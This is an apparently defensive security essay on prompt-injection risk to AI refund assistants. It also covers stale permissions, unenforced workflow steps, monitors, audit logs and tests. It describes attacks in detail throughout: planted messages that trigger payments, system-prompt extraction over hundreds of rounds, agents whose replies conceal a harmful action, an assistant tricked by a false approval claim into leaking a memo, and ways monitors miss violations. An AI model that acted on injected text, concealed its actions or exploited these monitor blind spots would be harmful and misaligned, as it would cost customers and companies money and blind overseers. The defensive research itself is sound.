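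TicketOracle lacks a check on which addresses the tool may contact. It has no stale role or out-of-order step, so the results bear on Maya's case only by analogy. In both applications, ordinary code carries out every tool call the model makes, so the company's safety depends on which model it chooses. The numbers probably don't apply to Maya's case, because a model may refuse to contact an administrative address but readily pay a refund, which is part of its routine work. The researchers did not test a version in which code checked the address, although they consider such checks the most important protection.

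A direct test would run the same attacks on the same agent with and without one of the two flaws. The closest measurement is in *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where retained approvals raised attack success by up to 35.1 percentage points in one benchmark.

### Attackers who don't need an agent

People can exploit both flaws without a language model. A demoted employee can press the button herself, and someone with an account can send the payment request without going through the page that hides it. One could therefore argue that prompt injection is a distraction and the retailer just has two access-control bugs.

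The application has two access-control bugs, which its developers should fix even if they never add an assistant. In most published cases of stale roles, the attacker must already be able to log in. An assistant that reads messages from the public gives anyone who can write to it a chance to exploit the same bugs.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a documented case of this in which a different check was missing. A shop's public chatbot looked up order numbers from visitors' messages without checking whose orders they were, and gave out other customers' email addresses and shipping details. Employees could presumably always have misused the same lookup, but the chatbot opened it to members of the public who had no direct access to the order system.

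An agent increases the risk from a stale role less than the risk from an unenforced step order. To exploit Maya's stale role, an outsider has to get a message to her assistant after her demotion, while her old role still works, and the outsider has no way of knowing when that is. Maya does know, so she may still be the person most likely to exploit it. An outsider can exploit an unenforced step order on any day, through any message that reaches any support lead's assistant.

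### Better models

One objection is that the size of the loss hardly matters if the success rate of prompt injection falls far enough, and the rate is falling. In Gray Swan's test, a series of 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the commonly used tests could no longer find much wrong with the company's latest models.

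Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result but statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. A saturated test shows only that a model resists the attacks in that test. OpenAI responded by training an automated attacker to find new ones, which suggests it did not consider the problem solved. *FrontierBreach*, the security vendor PromptArmor's own benchmark, includes successful attacks on models from every leading provider, among them Gemini 4 Carbon, which had nearly the lowest attack success rate in Gray Swan's results.

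Training against more attacks doesn't necessarily help either. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden. They retrained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on successful attacks found by two automated tools, then tested it against attack methods that weren't in its training data. In the worst results, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 test cases against the version trained on 7,132 attacks, and in 11 against the version trained on 4,282. The larger collection seems to have consisted mostly of reworded versions of the same few tricks.

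The researchers then built a training system that rewards new techniques. Standard attacks on the resulting models succeeded less than half a percent of the time, but attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 cases. The researchers had chosen those cases as known weak spots, and the models were small, so 10% would be a pessimistic estimate for a leading model. But both results came from the same training method, and testing it only with standard attacks would have made the problem look nearly solved.

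*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compares defences that rely on the model with one that doesn't. An automated attacker tried to extract three secrets from a system prompt, sending ten messages a round and building on those that had come closest. A written rule against revealing credentials failed in round 49. Telling the model to rank the system prompt above the user worked until round 247, and repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt worked until round 277. A filter in ordinary code blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks, whether the filter was used alone or with the other defences.

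The study is less decisive than it sounds. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Pro, an old model, with its safety filters off. The attacker typed directly into the chat and tried to extract information rather than trigger actions. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences. And when Deep and colleagues combined all the defences except the output filter, 5,000 attacks produced only minor leaks, so the imperfect defences worked quite well together. Even so, the filter's result is encouraging for the refund assistant, because its payment code only has to read the refund's record, which is easier than recognising a secret in whatever the model writes.

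Better models reduce the expected loss from these flaws in proportion to the fall in the attack success rate. A retailer that uses one of the most robust models and rarely receives hostile messages may go years without losing anything this way. But the expected loss also depends on the number of attempts, and usage can grow faster than the success rate falls. At a 0.2% success rate, 10,000 planted messages a year would produce about 20 successful attacks. If the application doesn't enforce the order of workflow steps, each one could cost $60,000, a loss that one extra condition in the payment code would prevent. Models also make forbidden calls without an attacker, as Vuppala's access-request assistant did.

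### Harm through permitted actions

Even if the application checks every role and every step correctly, so that the agent can do only what its user may do, prompt injection can still cause harm. L(A) can be above zero even when A contains only permitted actions.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian retell an example from earlier research on chatbots that query databases. An attacker adds a record containing an instruction to say that there are no job postings. When a visitor later asks which jobs are available, the chatbot says there are none. The attack gives job seekers a false answer without relying on a stale role or a missing workflow step, because the chatbot is allowed to read the table and answer the question.

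Maya's assistant could do similar damage even if both flaws were fixed and her new role were in force. Her role lets her view refunds, so the assistant is allowed to tell a customer about one. A planted message could make it say that a valid claim has failed, or that a payment is on its way when nobody has ordered one. It could also quote one customer's refund history to another, if the application checks whether Maya may read a record but not who will receive the answer.

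Tom's assistant has more permissions, so it can go wrong in more ways. Any support employee is allowed to reject a refund that nobody has verified yet, so his assistant could reject a whole morning's honest claims, and each rejection would be permitted. Because a rejection is final, those customers would have to apply again. The assistant could also file hundreds of new refund requests. The order check would stop it from paying them, but a colleague would still have to read the queue, and a tired approver may let a few bad requests through.

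Narrower rules can block some of these actions. The retailer could limit how many rejections an assistant can make in an hour, or allow only people to make them. It can't block every action, because a support assistant has to read records and write replies to be useful. Checks on roles or steps can't catch a false reply to a customer, because they have nothing to compare the text with. To prevent false replies, the retailer depends on the model to resist the planted message, or on Maya to read the draft before she sends it.

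## Why the model looks normal and how the flaws are found

Many companies watch their agents with a monitor, a program that reads the model's inputs and outputs and raises an alarm when it detects a model anomaly. Model anomalies are visible signs of trouble in the model's output, reasoning or choice of tools. Suppose the retailer has a good monitor, and at 10:20 the assistant calls the payment tool for refund 312. The assistant uses that tool all day, the refund number is valid, and the application accepts Maya's token.

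The payment is wrong because the user database has listed Maya in a view-only role since 10:00 and the approvals table has no row for refund 312. The monitor doesn't read either source.

### Identical requests with different answers

The monitor scores each call from the information it receives. Suppose Maya requests the same payment at 9:50 and at 10:20, after the same conversation. Only the time differs, and without a record of when her role changed, the monitor can't use the time to tell whether she is still authorized. It therefore gives both calls the same score, and no threshold or better model can make it allow the first and block the second.

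*ResidualAuth* (2026), a set of tests for agents with revocable permissions, includes cases where the same final request can be right to allow or right to refuse, depending on who granted and revoked what beforehand. In one case, an agent asks to post a message to a channel, and the correct answer is to refuse because somebody has revoked the grant its permission came from. The grader replays the history of grants in ordinary code instead of using a model to judge.

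Even a monitor built to judge authorisation may lack the facts it needs. In *ToolFence* (2026), a model judges each tool call before it runs, based on the user's authenticated request, the proposed tool and arguments, a label for each argument's source, and up to twelve recent calls. If it is unsure about a call that changes something, it refuses. It could well stop an assistant that pays a refund when Maya asked only for a summary of her messages. But if she did ask for the payment, none of those inputs would show that she had been demoted.

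The retailer could give the monitor Maya's current role and the approval record. A few lines of ordinary code could then compare them with the call, so the retailer wouldn't need a model for that decision.

### Violations without an attacker

Suppose nobody has planted any text. Maya hasn't read the email about her new role, and at 10:24 she asks the assistant to pay refund 313, which Tom has approved. The payment code reads her old role and pays. This violates her permissions just as the attack did, but the model has done what its user asked, so nothing in its behavior is anomalous.

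Santos-Grueiro produced violations like this with three customer-service tasks from the public benchmark τ-bench (changing an address, returning an item and cancelling an order). He added a permission to act on the customer's account and revoked it just before the agent's first change. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemma 4 made the unauthorised change in all 12 runs. The benchmark's scorer gave every run full marks because it checks only the shop's database, and the permission was stored elsewhere. In another version, the models could learn of the revocation by querying the permission's status, and those that queried it made no change to the account.

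Sometimes the model writes nothing between the loss of authority and the action, so a monitor of its output has no new text to check. LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person approves it and then run the call without returning to the model. Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant facts during the pause, and all 28 pending writes went through without authority.

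### What monitors do catch

Prompt injection often leaves traces in the model's reasoning. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replayed tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated assistants, up to the point where the agent read planted text, then reran the rest of each task several times. In banking tasks where some reruns obeyed the planted instruction and others resisted it, most of the runs that obeyed discussed the instruction in their reasoning, but so did nearly half of those that resisted. A mention therefore shows that the model noticed the instruction, but not that it will obey.

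Injections are easier to detect from the tool call. Jia and colleagues showed GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the user's request, the tool output containing the injection and the agent's calls, without telling them what the attacker had planted. The two models scored between 0.97 and 1.00 at recognising calls that followed an injection, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o, an older model, often could not tell planted calls from requested ones. A judge that checks tool calls has no advance warning, so the program running the model has to hold each call until the judge decides.

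The agent's reasoning can also look harmless when the outcome is already fixed. In one banking run, the planted text contained an instruction to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent was looking for last month's bill and had not mentioned a password or the planted text. It then changed the password, and did the same in all four reruns from that point. All six monitors that read the reasoning had scored the run near zero.

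AgentDojo's planted calls may also be unusually easy to recognise, since many contain an attacker's account number or address. By contrast, a planted call to pay refund 312 would send money to a real customer through the assistant's usual tool.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition whose organisers chose harmful actions close to the agent's task. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply concealed it. In one scenario, an assistant asked to find urgent emails marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

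When the model carried out the harmful action, the attack met all the criteria about 53% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5. Many of the other replies presumably contained some sign of the attack, though a reply could also fail another criterion. The models date from 2025 and the attackers could read the whole conversation in advance, so these rates are weak evidence about a current support desk.

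Some companies use a small classifier to screen incoming text for prompt injections before the model reads it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen of these detectors, setting each to wrongly flag 1% of harmless text. One called PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2% in AgentDojo. The best detector on AgentDojo, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82% there and every injection in a set of retail product names, but only 38% on the first benchmark.

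False alarm rates varied just as much. A ProtectAI detector at its default setting would have interrupted 69% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. Liu advises testing a detector on the agent's own tool outputs, which for the retailer would mean customers' messages and refund records.

An alarm from any of these monitors is a good reason to hold a payment and investigate, but the lack of an alarm is no evidence that the company authorised the payment, because the monitors don't check for authorisation.

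### A log that reveals both flaws

The company's records contain the missing facts, so searching them can find violations whatever the cause. The log below covers half an hour of refund payments. In the role history, Maya is a support lead (version 7) until 10:00 and view only (version 8) afterwards. Tom is a support lead throughout.

| Time | Person | Sent from | Refund | Permission version used | Refund's state | Approval | Result |
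|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | Maya | Assistant | 310 | 7 | Approved | A51 | Paid |
| 10:12 | Tom | Assistant | 311 | 3 | Verified | None | Paid |
| 10:20 | Maya | Assistant | 312 | 7 | Verified | None | Paid |
| 10:24 | Maya | Assistant | 313 | 7 | Approved | A52 | Paid |
| 10:26 | Maya | Refund page | 314 | 8 | Approved | A53 | Refused |

Two queries find the violations:

```
stale privileges:
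    for each action that the application allowed
        find the person's role at that time in the role history
        report the action if that role lacks the permission

out-of-order payments:
    for each payment that the application allowed
        search the approvals table for an approval that
            names this refund, amount and recipient,
            is earlier than the payment,
            and was neither used nor withdrawn by then
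        report the payment if there is no such approval
```

The first query reports the payments at 10:20 and 10:24, and the second reports those at 10:12 and 10:20. Planted text caused the payment at 10:20 and Maya's honest request caused the one at 10:24, but neither query depends on what caused a payment. The refusal at 10:26 shows that the refund page reads her current role and the assistant's payment tool doesn't.

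The first query also reports people who never had the permission, which points to a missing check rather than a stale privilege.

Both queries have to read the authoritative tables. If the log recorded only the role the payment code used, Maya would appear as a support lead at 10:20 and the entry would look correct. The company also has to keep old roles, since a database that overwrites them can't show what Maya was allowed to do last month.

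An outdated version number doesn't by itself prove a violation. Shajari points out that the number records that someone's authority changed, but not whether it increased or decreased. If Maya's employer had promoted her at 10:00, a payment under version 7 would have been harmless.

### What each entry should contain

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Time, from the server's clock | Places the action before or after a role change |
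| Person | Identifies whose authority the application used, even if a queue worker acted |
| Agent and session | Separates the assistant's calls from Maya's own clicks |
| Tool and arguments | Supplies the refund, amount and recipient to compare with the approval |
| Permission version | Identifies the copy of the role that the code relied on |
| Workflow state and record version | Shows which steps were complete and whether the refund changed after approval |
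| Approval number and count of uses | Reveals two payments under one approval |
| Original request | Links an 18:00 payment to the request that queued it at 9:50 |
| Result and reason | Records refusals as well as payments |

Counting how many times an approval is used matters because agents retry. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how one approval can produce several actions when an agent replans or resumes after a crash, even if each attempt has a new single-use token.

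Ordinary code should write the entries, because a model may misreport what it did. The agent should have no way to edit them. Shah and Kathrotia also have each new entry include a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous entry's contents, so altering or deleting an entry would break the chain of hashes.

Existing agent logs often lack the information needed to check multi-step rules. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed logs from earlier agent runs through a checker for such rules. The logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times, and the checker flagged 29% of harmless runs.

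Shah and Kathrotia tested their own format on 120 harmless runs and 120 with deliberate faults, including reused approvals. A log of tool calls alone revealed 17% of the faults, while the full records revealed 98% with no false alarms. A high score was likely because they chose both the faults and the fields, and none of the six kinds of fault was a demotion or a skipped workflow step. The overhead looks small, since recording an action took about 22 microseconds and 711 bytes.

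Refusals are worth monitoring too. *Control Objective*, G5 Cybersecurity's copy of a chapter from version 4 of OWASP's verification standard, requires monitoring for attempts to perform actions out of order. Forty refused payments in two minutes cost the retailer nothing but may mean that somebody has planted a message.

The queries find only violations that have already happened. If the retailer demoted nobody during a session last year and every payment happened to have an approval, both queries return nothing, even if the application has both flaws.

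### Tests that owners can run

Much of the work is ordinary software testing. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classified 529 vulnerabilities in open-source software for language models and found that 81.5% were traditional faults, such as weak access control, rather than faults specific to language models. About two-thirds of the reports came from a platform that pays people to find flaws.

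The retailer should run the tests on a copy of the application with invented customers and no connection to the bank. The tester should call the tools directly, without a model, because a model that refuses to follow hostile text can hide a missing check.

**Demote a user with every kind of connection open.** OWASP's testing guide has a procedure for logout that adapts well to demotion. Y-Security's *Testing for Logout Functionality* (2026), a copy of that page, lists a visible logout control and an inactivity timeout among the requirements for ending sessions securely. An older version, OWASP's *Testing for logout functionality*, warns that someone who has just logged out of an application may be able to get back in through the single sign-on portal. For a demotion, the test could run as follows:

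1. Log in as a test support lead on the refund page, in the assistant's chat, in a shared document and with an API token.
2. Pay one approved test refund through each connection that allows payments, and perform some other restricted action through the rest, to confirm that they all work.
3. Demote the user and note the time.
4. Repeat the actions every few seconds and record when each connection first refuses.
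5. Start again with a new user for each way of changing a role, such as the admin page, the company directory and the command line.

The staleness window is the longest delay the test found. Testing only the ordinary pages would have missed Open WebUI's flaw, which affected live connections.

**Deleting a user with a queued job.** The tester queues a refund to run in ten minutes, sets up a weekly report, then deletes the user who requested them. After ten minutes, the refund should still be unpaid, or a named colleague should have taken it over. The tester checks the weekly report the same way when it is next due. A second run should demote the user instead, because some code rejects a job if the user no longer exists but never checks whether an existing user's role has changed.

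To check whether a step can run without the one before it, the tester puts a refund into each of its five states and tries all five steps in each. The application should refuse any step the process doesn't allow in that state. The tester also checks that permitted steps work, because an application that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

Y-Security's *Testing for the Circumvention of Work Flows* reproduces the OWASP guide's page on this test. The page recommends calling later steps without the earlier ones, replaying and reordering requests, and changing any status value that the caller supplies. It also lists running dependent steps in parallel as a common form of abuse. According to the guide, testers have to write these cases by hand from the application's requirements because each workflow is different. For refunds, the table of permitted steps supplies most of the cases, and the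 tester should repeat them through the evening batch and the store-credit tool.

Reading an agent's code can reveal approvals that cover too much. Zhang and colleagues, who measured how retained approvals raise attack success, find each place where the code skips asking the user again, trace that decision back to the original approval, and record which details of the approved action the code kept. If the code kept the tool's name but not the amount, an approval for $40 would also cover $4,000.

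### Judging a test by the application's records

Companies can also buy or download red-teaming tools that automatically generate attacks on an agent. If a tool reports no successful attacks, the application may have resisted them, or they may never have reached the agent. A reported success can also be wrong, because the agent's output may describe an action the agent didn't take.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for the services themselves, with 46 scenarios in 10 open-source agent applications. Each scenario fixes the starting data, the security policy, the attacker's goal and what the attacker may interact with. A separate program then checks the application's records for the violation. In one scenario, a shop assistant's task doesn't authorise any refunds. The program compares the shop's payments before and after the run and counts a violation only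 if a payment changed to "refunded" during the run. It ignores the agent's reply and the service's own verdict.

So far Zhou and colleagues have published two case studies, both with a service called Promptfoo. In the first, a coding agent received ten messages and never revealed the secret key that Promptfoo targeted.

In the second case, an ordinary member of a company chat asked an assistant for figures from a memo marked for management only. The assistant refused until the member claimed that a project lead had approved the request. It then accepted the claim without looking for a recorded approval, got the figures from a private agent that was never told who wanted them, and posted them in the chat. The inspecting program found the figures in both the private agent's reply and the chat. A payment tool that accepts "Tom approved it" from a message has a similar flaw.

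Two runs aren't enough to judge how good Promptfoo is or how often such applications fail, and none of the 46 scenarios withdraws a permission during a session. The method would still suit the retailer's tests. After trying to pay refund 312, the tester should check the refund's status and the outbox, since a tool can return an error after ordering the payment.

### Catching violations as they happen

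*BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) describes a program that sits in front of an unmodified web application and checks live traffic for access-control violations. BACGuard identifies the user from the token or session store, looks up the requested record's owner in the database, and blocks the request if the user isn't allowed to access that record. Ordinary code makes 88 to 90% of the decisions. A language model handles most of the rest, mainly by checking whether a response leaks someone else's data.

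BACGuard blocked every attack in tests on six applications, three of which had published vulnerabilities. The 150 attacks on one of the six were five attacks repeated 30 times each. A conventional web firewall blocked 40% of them and a quarter of the harmless requests, because a request for another user's record has the same form as a request for one's own. On an application that Ndebugre had not used during development, BACGuard blocked all five attempts to read other people's vehicle locations and gave the owner access.

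It blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests in a larger test. With 95% confidence, the true rate of false alarms on such traffic is below 0.22%, or 22 wrongly blocked requests in every 10,000. A script generated the traffic, so real users may do legitimate things that the test didn't include.

The method depends on ownership data that BACGuard can read, but ownership doesn't always determine who may see a record. In a test with shared records, a rule that admitted only owners blocked three of five legitimate requests. BACGuard avoided this by also reading the tables that store sharing data and leaving unclear cases to the application or a human reviewer. The method fits refunds less well because neither Maya nor Tom owns the refunds they handle. Their right to pay one depends on their role and the refund's state.

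Ndebugre tested nine kinds of broken access control, but not stale sessions or out-of-order steps. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) describes a detector that handles revocation. In a test that revoked access partway through, the detector blocked every request after the revocation and no legitimate request before it. But it relies on a trusted message that access has been revoked, so if a role changes without such a message, the detector will presumably keep accepting the old permission.

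A version of BACGuard for refunds could check Maya's current role and the refund's approval on every request. It would still miss an approval that a colleague withdraws between that check and the payment, and any refund the queue worker pays without a web request.
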